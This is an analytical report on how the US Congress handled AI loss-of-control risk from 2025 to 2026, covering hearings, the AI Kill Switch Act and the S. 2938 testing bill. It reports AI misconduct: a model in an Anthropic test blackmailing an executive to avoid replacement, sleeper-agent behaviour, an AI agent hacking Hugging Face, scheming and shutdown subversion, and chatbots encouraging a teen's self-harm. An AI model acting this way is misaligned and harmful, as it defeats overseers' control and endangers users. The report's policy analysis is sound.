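House members discussed the risk of losing control of AI, which hardly came up in the Senate fight over the moratorium. On 25 June 2025, the day Cruz released his revised text, the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The chairman, Republican John Moolenaar of Michigan, and most of the 16 members present wanted to discuss how to beat China. A few members from both parties also asked what would happen if nobody could control the systems that the two countries were racing to build.

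### The witnesses

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told the House Select Committee on China he thought it might be possible to build "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027 (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, official transcript, 2025). He said America could win the race to build it but also had to get safety right, because people could misuse such systems and the systems could do things their makers never intended.

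Clark's example of unintended behaviour came from an Anthropic test. Researchers had Claude Opus 4, then the company's most advanced model, act as an assistant at a fictional firm. They gave it emails implying that an executive would soon replace it with another AI system and that the executive was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the executive replaced it. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, and that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world.

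Mark Beall had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the committee that America was in two races, one against China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of what they built. He asked Congress for a classified programme to measure that risk, and said the United States should consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems looked imminent.

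Beall (2025) was blunter in his written testimony, where he said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States and China might need a treaty. He did not repeat that phrase or mention a treaty when he spoke, probably because a committee set up to confront Beijing was unlikely to welcome talk of treaties. Much of the rest of his testimony matched the White House's position, since he also called for deregulation, faster military adoption and exports of American AI.

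Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, thought it difficult, if not impossible, to predict how AI would develop. He worried more about American hesitation than about the technology.

### What the members feared

The table covers the chairman and the six members whose remarks dealt most closely with control of AI. "Fear of the technology" means the member expressed worry about AI acting against human wishes, regardless of who built it.

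| Member | Relevant remark | Fear of China winning | Fear of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar (Republican, Michigan) | Called AI a strategic technology in a new Cold War | Yes | Not expressed |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) | Asked about AI that does its own research | Yes | Yes |
| Neal Dunn (Republican, Florida) | Asked whether his computer could turn on him | Yes | Yes |
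| Dusty Johnson (Republican, South Dakota) | Said the testimony had probably frightened many members | Yes | Unclear |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat, Illinois) | Showed a clip of *The Matrix* | Yes | Yes |
| Ritchie Torres (Democrat, New York) | Compared the race to superintelligence to the Manhattan Project | Yes | Not expressed |
| Jill Tokuda (Democrat, Hawaii) | Asked whether any state might lose control of its AI | Yes | Yes |

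Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, went furthest. After the film clip, he described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, and said that no AGI system, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe". He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to humans. He did not explain how anyone would check that a system met these requirements, and Beall later told the committee that AI developers were practising "alchemy" because they could not open up their systems and reason about how they worked.

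Krishnamoorthi also announced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. Moolenaar joined him on that bill, but Krishnamoorthi did not mention him or any other Republican as a partner on the AGI bill.

Moran started from a conventional Republican position, that American innovators would win if the government got out of their way. He then said AI systems would soon be able to conduct their own research and development and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control". He asked how America could benefit from this while keeping the same ability from China, and what red line China must not cross. Clark replied that nobody would want an AI system's successor to be designed by a system that occasionally tries blackmail. Beall put the red line at the point where an AGI-level system could take control of its own destiny and build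 its successors.

Moran agreed "absolutely" and returned to the need to win. He had asked for a limit on China, but the danger Beall described would be the same in a San Francisco laboratory. Moran did not say whether the limit should also bind American companies.

Dunn told Clark that he found the blackmail test disturbing and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies did this research and published it. He pointed instead to China, saying the severe risks could come from Chinese models that nobody had studied as closely. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese system could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said it could, and that Anthropic would need about a month to test a single model for such a "sleeper agent". Dunn said he was "not sure" he felt "a lot better".

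Johnson's remark, which Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* includes in a round-up of comments from the hearing, is easy to over-read. In the transcript, he went straight on to say that America had to win, and asked where it should put its data centres. No Republican used the word "superintelligence", and the others who spoke kept to China, chips and the federal–state question. Ashley Hinson of Iowa also asked Clark about conflicts of interest, noting that some of his colleagues had worked for the Biden administration or for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, complained that most of the talk was orchestrated rhetoric about democracy and winning, but found some of the questions excellent.

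### Why a race might have no winner

Under Beall's distinction between two races, someone can hold both fears without contradiction. In the commercial and military race, AI is a tool, and the country with the better tool gains at its rival's expense as long as the tool does what its owner wants. A country gains nothing from being the first to build an uncontrollable system, and the disasters Beall listed, such as wrecked power grids and incurable viruses, would cross borders. Each side therefore has a selfish reason to avoid building such a system and to want its rival to avoid it too.

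Torres would presumably have disputed the premise. He said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the century's superpower and set the rules for everyone else. This argument holds only if that country can control what it has built. If so, hurrying is reasonable, but otherwise Torres's Manhattan Project would hasten an accident. The hearing did little to settle whether such control is possible. The blackmail test showed that a model could act against its operators in a contrived situation, but a superintelligent system might be easier or much harder to control than that model.

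Tokuda also asked whether China or Russia losing control of its own advanced AI could have global consequences "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order", and whether it could produce an independent AI actor that every country would have to deal with. If so, American safety rules would not be enough, and the United States would need either an agreement with its rivals or some means of holding them back. Tokuda ran out of time and asked the witnesses to answer in writing. Clark's replies, submitted in September in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), address questions from two other Democrats but not hers.

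### The cost of going slower

Johnson raised the main objection when he told Clark that safety and speed seemed to conflict and asked how much getting safety right would hurt America's chances. Clark answered that people buy cars because they have airbags and seat belts, and that safer AI would likewise win customers. The analogy works for ordinary reliability, which buyers can notice and will pay for. It works less well for catastrophic risk, because when an AI supplier prevents a disaster, everyone benefits and the company buying the system gets only a tiny share of that benefit.

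Johnson said he wanted to believe Clark, then asked Mahnken whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. "Absolutely," Mahnken said. Mahnken (2025) warned in his written statement, *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, that America could fail if it "take[s] counsel of our fears" and lets China overtake it. He also told the committee he suspected that China was having no parallel conversation about AI's risks. He offered no evidence for this, and China's stricter rules on AI suggest otherwise. But he did not oppose all rules. When Dunn asked him what mistakes Congress might make, he first named letting the free market rule.

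How much a delay would hurt the United States depends on the size of its lead. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, estimated that two versions of R1, the best-known model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were each about six months behind the American frontier when they came out. A lead of that size would survive a month of testing before each release, but not a year's halt unless China halted as well. The estimate came from Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and was asking Congress for tighter controls on chip exports.

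Beall also replied that America could take some care at home if it slowed China down, because what mattered was each country's speed relative to the other. He cited a report that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips to China in the previous year, which suggested that existing controls left plenty of room to slow China further. He added that light rules now could prevent heavy ones later. In his account, lax treatment of nuclear power had led to an accident and then to a regulatory overreaction that deprived the country of much of its nuclear energy.

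None of this was a demand for compulsory testing. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark said it was too early because the government and industry first had to agree on the tests, which he hoped they would do within a year. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme at the end of September.

### Counting the members who take it seriously

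*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. It used a second model, GPT-4o, to score how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China. The post found that few members took AGI seriously and that a standard measure of political ideology did not predict which ones did.

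About 20 members qualified as "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is a real prospect. They include the Democrats Blumenthal, Bill Foster and Chris Murphy and the independent Bernie Sanders, all of whom the author also rates as at least somewhat concerned about safety. Two Republicans, Rick Crawford of Arkansas and Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, are listed as worried only about losing the race to China. The author warns that the method is subjective and noisy, and a model that rates politicians from search results can easily score a passing remark as a conviction.

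NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* describes a broader database of members' statements and bills on AI of every kind, and reports that views now largely follow party lines. Democrats mostly want more guardrails, and Republicans mostly want a hands-off approach. The two findings are compatible, since a Republican and a Democrat may both expect AGI, and the Republican may conclude that America should build it faster.

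Some Republicans outside the China committee asked about the technology itself. Nancy Mace of South Carolina, chairing a hearing in September 2025, asked a witness when a "singularity" might occur and about the risk of losing control, according to a summary in the newsletter Nimitz Tech. In the same round, she asked another witness why the moratorium mattered. At a later gathering of lawmakers, Eli Crane of Arizona asked whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, an article posted by Rep. Min's office.

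### Moran's shutdown bill

Politicians risk almost nothing by asking a question at a hearing. Moran went further on 23 July 2026, when he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if their operators offer them to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and report any serious incident within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order them to restrict a system or switch it off, with fines of up to $20 million a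 day for refusing.

The bill lists loss of control among the incidents that would justify an order. It defines this as a system pursuing, outside structured testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include subverting a monitoring mechanism or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Moran had moved from asking which line China must not cross to sponsoring limits on American companies. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Moran said that AI should keep advancing and that stewardship meant keeping the human ability to control it. Beall endorsed the bill by saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," a version of Clark's car argument.

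The bill has a large gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill exempts structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. These limits would also exclude much of what Moran and Beall discussed in 2025. A company could use an unreleased model to design its successor without coming under the bill, unless Homeland Security widened the definitions, which the text allows.

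By 2026 the bill was also less of a challenge to the White House than it would have been a year earlier. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu cited this as proof that the government needed a proper procedure instead of "a blunt trade instrument". A Republican who supported the bill could say it would refine a power that Trump's own officials had already used.

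The tracker PolicyRisk listed only 11 cosponsors of the bill by 5 October: nine Democrats and two Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida. Moran was the only one of the 16 members at the 2025 hearing who had cosponsored it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the session ended.

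## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill to test advanced AI before release

In June 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic told the House China committee that it was too early for mandatory outside tests of AI. On 29 September, Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to join a federal testing programme before release. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) first reported the bill, citing a sponsors' memo that gave loss of control and weaponisation by adversaries as examples of what the programme would study. Most Republican opponents of the moratorium had only asked Congress to leave the states alone, but Hawley was asking it to restrain the companies the White House relied on to beat China.

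### What the text requires

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate bill S. 2938) covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, used the same threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach it in about 116 days.

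The developer of such a system would have to take part in a programme at the Department of Energy and give the Energy Secretary, on request, whatever the programme needed, which could include the model's code, training data, weights and design details. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties. To "deploy" means to release or sell the system, or otherwise give access to it outside the developer's custody, including by publishing an open-source model. Anyone who broke these rules would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

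The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would offer standardised and classified tests. These would include red-team attacks, in which specialists try to break a model's safeguards as a skilled criminal or foreign agency would. Independent assessors would also examine models where feasible. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks, and the department would recommend ways to contain them.

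Three definitions determine what the testers would look for:

- Artificial superintelligence can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad goals, can match or exceed human performance across most domains, and could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.
- A loss-of-control scenario is any one of seven kinds of behaviour, which range from subverting a shutdown mechanism to acting against instructions.
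- Scheming is behaviour meant to deceive an AI system's designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives.

The definition of superintelligence is strict, because a system has to meet all three conditions or be easily modified to meet them. The definition of loss of control is much looser. Read literally, it includes a chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English. This breadth does little harm while the department is only collecting data, but it would matter a great deal if Congress later used the same definition as a ground for banning a model.

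Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight of advanced AI. If setting up the programme took the full 90 days, the plan would draw on at most nine months of testing. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. The Secretary would update it every year.

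The department would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The bill would only present nationalization to Congress as an option, not empower the government to take over a company, but even that is remarkable in a bill by a Republican senator. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

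### Participation without a pass mark

Some early reports described a stricter bill than the one Hawley introduced. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said that no company could release a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) wrote of "testing and approval before deployment". The bill contains no safety criteria and does not assign anyone to approve models. Developers comply by taking part in the testing program and providing what the Secretary requests.

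A company that trained a model above the threshold, refused the department's request for the weights, and then sold access to the model for 100 days would break both the duty to share materials and the ban on deployment. At $1 million a day, the fine for those 100 days would be at least $100 million. Days of refusal before the release would add to the fine, because refusing is itself a violation. The bill sets no maximum and leaves unclear whether a company that breaks both rules pays twice.

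If a company hands over everything the department requests and the red team finds that its model conceals its abilities and tries to disable its own shutdown mechanism, the department must describe those risks in its report. The company can still release the model immediately afterward without paying a fine.

| What the developer does | Does the bill forbid the release? | Minimum fine over 100 days |
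|---|---|---|
| Trains above the threshold, withholds the weights on request, releases the model | Yes | $100 million |
| Trains above the threshold, cooperates fully, receives an alarming report, releases the model | No | None |
| Trains above the threshold, cooperates fully, uses the model only inside the company | There is no release to forbid | None |
| Trains just below the threshold, tells the department nothing, releases the model | No | None |

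The department would still have some power to delay a model's release. The bill does not define participation, sets no deadline for finishing a test and does not limit how many requests the Energy Secretary may make. A Secretary who disliked a model could keep asking for more material, and the developer might not dare to release the model while a request was outstanding. The same discretion would let a Secretary who favoured the industry ask for almost nothing.

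The fine might also be too small to deter a company that has spent billions on a model. At the minimum rate it comes to $365 million a year, which such a company could accept to keep the model on the market, although a court could impose more. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, however, said the fine would hurt even the largest companies and probably deter them from treating it as a business expense.

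### The weakness of the threshold

The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer that used that many or fewer could release its model without telling the Energy Department, however capable the model was.

When the bill appeared, Biometric Update pointed out that better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power, so a dangerous system might fall below the bill's computing threshold. But a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would be closer to what the sponsors care about, but someone would have to test each model to determine whether the testing requirement applied.

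The bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition to change the number, but the change would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Such a resolution normally has to go through the same steps as a bill, so updating the definition would be nearly as hard as passing a new law. This procedure would protect small developers from a Secretary who wanted to expand the programme, but it would also leave the programme with an obsolete threshold whenever Congress was slow to act, as it has consistently been on AI.

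### The case for the bill

Supporters mostly valued the bill for the information it would produce. Companies decide for themselves what to disclose about their models, and Congress can hardly choose sensible rules without knowing what the models can do. The bill's stated purpose is to base regulation on "empirical testing", and Hawley presented it as a way to better inform Congress and the public.

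Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, based his endorsement of the bill on the industry's predictions. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, quotes him saying that if Silicon Valley is right about building AI that can "supersede human intelligence", Congress has to get serious about federal oversight. People who doubt superintelligence can accept this argument, because it obliges companies either to submit to testing or to stop making such claims.

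The bill's warmest response came from people who regard superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds this view, praised the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) for leaving open even the option of nationalisation. MIRI conceded that the bill would not by itself prevent anyone from building superintelligence too early, but hoped that a compulsory programme would give the government technical skill. It also hoped the programme would set a precedent for imposing costs, even small ones, on AI developers, a precedent that the bill's opponents feared.

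### Objections and replies

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid technological progress, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as Reason reported. On this view, the bill is in effect a licensing law. Patrick Coyle, who writes about chemical and industrial security, made the complaint more precisely. Coyle (2025), in *Review*, acknowledged that the bill gives the Energy Department no power to regulate, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is regulation in practice and would certainly lead to more. Defenders reply that the department cannot refuse a release because of what a test finds, and that only Congress could add a licence later. This answers the charge of a formal veto but not Coyle's prediction, since the bill requires the department to recommend licensing requirements within a year.

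The critics' best-documented worry is that model weights would be stolen. In April 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* attacked the same testing provisions, which Marsha Blackburn had by then copied into a larger draft law. A file of model weights can fit on a thumb drive and may embody billions of dollars of research, and every additional copy gives thieves another target. The foundation counted 159 successful intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014. It also cited the SolarWinds breach of 2020, when Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks, and a July 2025 attack on a Kansas City plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons.

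The department would not have to collect copies of model weights, because developers hand them over only on request, and staff could in principle test a model on its developer's own computers. Federal public records law also lets agencies withhold trade secrets. But S. 2938 has no rules on how the department must store what it receives, and Coyle noted that it does not limit what the department may share. An amendment could fix both problems without weakening the tests. Under the bill as introduced, companies would have to trust an agency that foreign hackers have repeatedly broken into, so a senator worried about China has good reason to hesitate.

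The foundation also thought the programme redundant because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested models by agreement with their developers. S. 2938 gives the Energy Department no new money for the work. In the bill's defence, the department runs some of the world's most powerful computers and has long experience with national security research, and a company can leave a voluntary arrangement. The foundation considered that freedom "a healthy equilibrium". It objected to mandatory testing as well as to the choice of agency, and did not want the centre to become an "FDA for AI models".

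The bill also creates a problem for open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and alter. It treats publication like a sale and counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer. A university group that retrained a large open model could therefore owe the government material about the original training that the group never had. The counterargument is that the case for testing before release is strongest for open models, because nobody can recall published weights. Congress could exempt people who only modify a model that the department has already examined. The bill would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. Blackburn's draft would require them to appoint an agent in the United States whom people could sue, but S. 2938 does not.

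Supporters were more troubled that companies could train a dangerous model and use it internally without triggering the ban on deployment. MIRI wanted disclosure before training and before internal use. The bill gives the Secretary slightly more power than this criticism implies, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who takes "steps to initiate a training run" of a covered system for commercial use. The Secretary could arguably ask such a company about an unreleased model, but the company would not have to volunteer anything, and the department would need to know what to ask for.

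The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed how much this gap matters. The attack began inside a company's own test, so a ban on release would not have prevented it. Daniel Ho of Stanford University had already argued that testing before release is "important, but it is not enough", according to Biometric Update. He wanted developers to report accidents as well, so that the government could learn from failures that no test had predicted. S. 2938 requires yearly updates to Congress but creates no standing system for reporting incidents.

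### How Hawley presented it

Under the bill, the department would assess "existential threats to humanity", among other things. Hawley was less direct in public. In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), he said that Congress must not let "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections" take a back seat to AI. Blumenthal listed infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither senator mentioned superintelligence in the announcement. On X, Hawley emphasised American jobs.

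The bill's text is better evidence than the press statements of what the sponsors were prepared to legislate, because its references to scheming and self-replication must have been deliberate. The press statements better show what Hawley expected Republican voters and colleagues to care about. He evidently thought they would find arguments about jobs and Big Tech more persuasive than warnings about the loss of human control, although his bill lists loss of control first among the incidents.

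### The second Republican

No other Republican cosponsored Hawley's bill in 2025. The American Institute of Physics' bill page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists one Democratic cosponsor and no Republicans. Blackburn signed on in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). Months later, *S. 2938*, a page on the legislative tracker LegisLetter, still listed only Blumenthal and Blackburn as cosponsors. It showed that none of the other 14 Republicans on the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chaired and which was responsible for the bill, had signed.

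Cosponsorship is an imperfect measure of support. A senator may be willing to vote for a bill without signing it, and one who favoured testing could have been put off by the bill's language on nationalisation. Still, signing carries much less political risk than voting against Trump's budget, and only two of the Senate's 53 Republicans had signed.

Blackburn's signature reflects some change in her position. In June 2025 she had accepted a moratorium that did not exempt state laws on frontier models. That December, her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) outlined a national AI law to protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities" but did not mention testing for loss of control. The version she released in March 2026 did include such testing. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* repeats Hawley's programme,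 including the ban on deployment without compliance, as one of 17 titles.

Blackburn had not broken with Trump, however. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that she told a Senate hearing he had asked her to "take a shot" at a starting point for talks. Her draft ran to nearly 300 pages and absorbed many other senators' bills, including Hawley's measures on chatbots and jobs. The White House did not endorse it, and a spokesperson avoided addressing it directly.

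Senator Blackburn's allies gave different reasons for backing her draft. In her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, Mark Beall's organisation, praised her for strengthening the Energy Department's ability to test the most advanced systems, and warned of superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the provisions on model evaluation. Penny Nance of Concerned Women for America, a Christian conservative group, praised the priority given to children's safety. Mike Davis, who had helped to defeat the moratorium, wrote about children, workers, artists and the silencing of conservatives. Neither Nance nor Davis mentioned testing for loss of control.

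In June 2026 another Republican senator, Jim Banks of Indiana, wrote to the administration that AI might become able to improve itself without human help, and that federal testers should take this into account. He did not call for mandatory testing. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that he broadly supported Trump's new order on AI and cybersecurity and was discussing voluntary tests. By then Hawley was not alone in worrying about AI that designs its successors, but this shared concern did not bring him votes for his bill.

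### The alarm of September 2026

The bill's best opportunity came in September 2026, a year after its introduction, when several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products threatened human survival. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Hawley had already opened an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, as the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reported.

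Hawley and Blumenthal asked the congressional leadership for a vote on S. 2938. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley was milder towards the White House. He told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he was glad of it, but wanted "a little more process around it".

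Trump dismissed the alarm. On 14 September he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also said President Xi Jinping of China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes another post, in which he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies.

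Trump had said nothing in public during the fight over the moratorium, but a Republican who supported compulsory testing now had to contradict him. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, stayed close to the president's position. He said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that companies could "self-police", and that America would lose its lead over China if it paused AI development. S. 2938 would not pause development, so Johnson was responding to the calls for a slowdown rather than to Hawley's bill.

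Senate Republicans were less dismissive. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and considered it "the right approach", but he wondered whether it would win support. Cruz was also involved and hoped for a committee vote. Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to regulate itself through something like a Manhattan Project, after which Congress could write some of its rules into law. John Barrasso, Thune's deputy, did not expect any proposal to reach a vote. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that Tuesday, amid the alarm.

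Some Republicans were moving towards binding rules by other routes. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned a bill to make developers build a shutdown mechanism into their systems, according to Stanciuc (2026). Senate negotiators had also drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, a stronger power than anything in S. 2938, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, which made it more attractive to the technology industry but less attractive to many Democrats.

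Neither idea produced a law that month. Stanciuc quotes Rick Scott of Florida, who listed unfinished business such as the budget and asked the Associated Press, "So you think we’re going to get AI done?" Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported on 16 September that the chance to act before the midterm elections had nearly gone. By 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar both described their talks as stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress, and said he was "frustrated by that".

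That same Tuesday, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Cruz blocked it, according to Warner's office. The objection does not prove that Cruz opposed every safety law, since a committee chairman has an interest in bills going through his committee. But Hawley's bill, S. 2938, was before the committee Cruz chaired, and it did not get a vote there either.

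Trump chose a voluntary agreement. Also on 29 September, he and Johnson met privately with AI executives, and the White House announced that the executives had signed a commitment to certain safety values, which Trump called "morally binding". The document makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and describes "layers of controls and audits" that companies should adopt. A company that breaks the commitment may lose some public trust, whereas S. 2938 would fine a company that refused to take part in testing at least $1 million a day and bar it from selling its model.

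### Hawley's hearing on rogue agents

The next day, 30 September, Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents in a Senate homeland security subcommittee he chaired. The witnesses included the heads of three groups that study dangerous AI behaviour: Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley had also invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

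Hawley used the hearing mainly to promote a new bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also confirm that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Hawley compared AI to any other product and said that if an agent crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, the people who made it should be responsible. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He recommended strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

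Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without making the government judge each model. But lawsuits come after the damage, and no court could compensate people for a catastrophe on the scale that S. 2938 covers. Hobbhahn's proposal suited that danger better. He wanted evaluators embedded in AI companies during development and internal use, and he wanted companies to preserve the reasoning that agents write as they work. This would largely close the gap that MIRI had found in Hawley's first bill.

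The other Republicans who spoke mostly stayed closer to Trump. Scott said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged "fears" about the technology, then said the country had to keep innovating and not fall behind China. Ashley Moody of Florida was more interested in rules and asked about industry transparency and incident-reporting laws, but the harms she raised were fraud and danger to children. Roll Call quotes Blumenthal, not Hawley, urging support for S. 2938.

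The hearing was about AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, as favourable a setting as Hawley could have arranged, yet none of these three colleagues is reported to have endorsed his testing programme. Their remarks resemble those of the Republicans on the House China committee 15 months earlier, who admitted some unease and then went back to talking about the race with China. But in the months between, AI agents had attacked real companies and government websites.

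S. 2938 has not had a committee vote. LegisLetter records no action after the bill was introduced and referred to the Commerce Committee on the same day, and Cruz ruled out committee action on AI before the election. Congress had not passed the bill at the start of December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce it.

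## The 2025 hearing and bills on chatbots, liability and jobs

Two weeks before he introduced the testing bill, Hawley chaired a hearing at which three parents blamed chatbots for their sons' suicides or self-harm. By early November he had also backed three bills on AI's present harms and its effect on work. One, which would bar minors from companion chatbots, gained seven Republican sponsors, compared with two for the testing bill. Hawley was the only Republican sponsor of the other two, on lawsuits against AI companies and on layoffs, when they were introduced.

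### What the parents alleged

The Senate Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee held the hearing on 16 September 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called it the first major hearing by US lawmakers on chatbot safety. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists three of the subcommittee's six Republicans as attending: Hawley, Blackburn and Katie Britt of Alabama. Cruz was also a member but is not on the attendance list.

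Matthew Raine of California testified about his son Adam, who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Adam had started using it for homework and came to treat it as his closest confidant. Raine said the chatbot had discouraged Adam from letting his family see how much danger he was in, and had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. He also alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to release the model ahead of its competitors. Amy Klobuchar noted that, by Raine's written account, ChatGPT had referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times. The conversations continued when he ignored those referrals.

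Megan Garcia, who had written to Congress against the moratorium, said that chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters, had drawn her son Sewell into sexual role play and posed as licensed psychotherapists before he died. A mother from Texas, testifying as Jane Doe, said the same service had encouraged her son to injure himself and told him that killing his parents was an understandable response to limits on his screen time. He was living in a treatment centre. She said the company had forced her into arbitration under a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. Hawley described the cap as an offer of $100, and Doe agreed, although the term she had described was a limit on liability.

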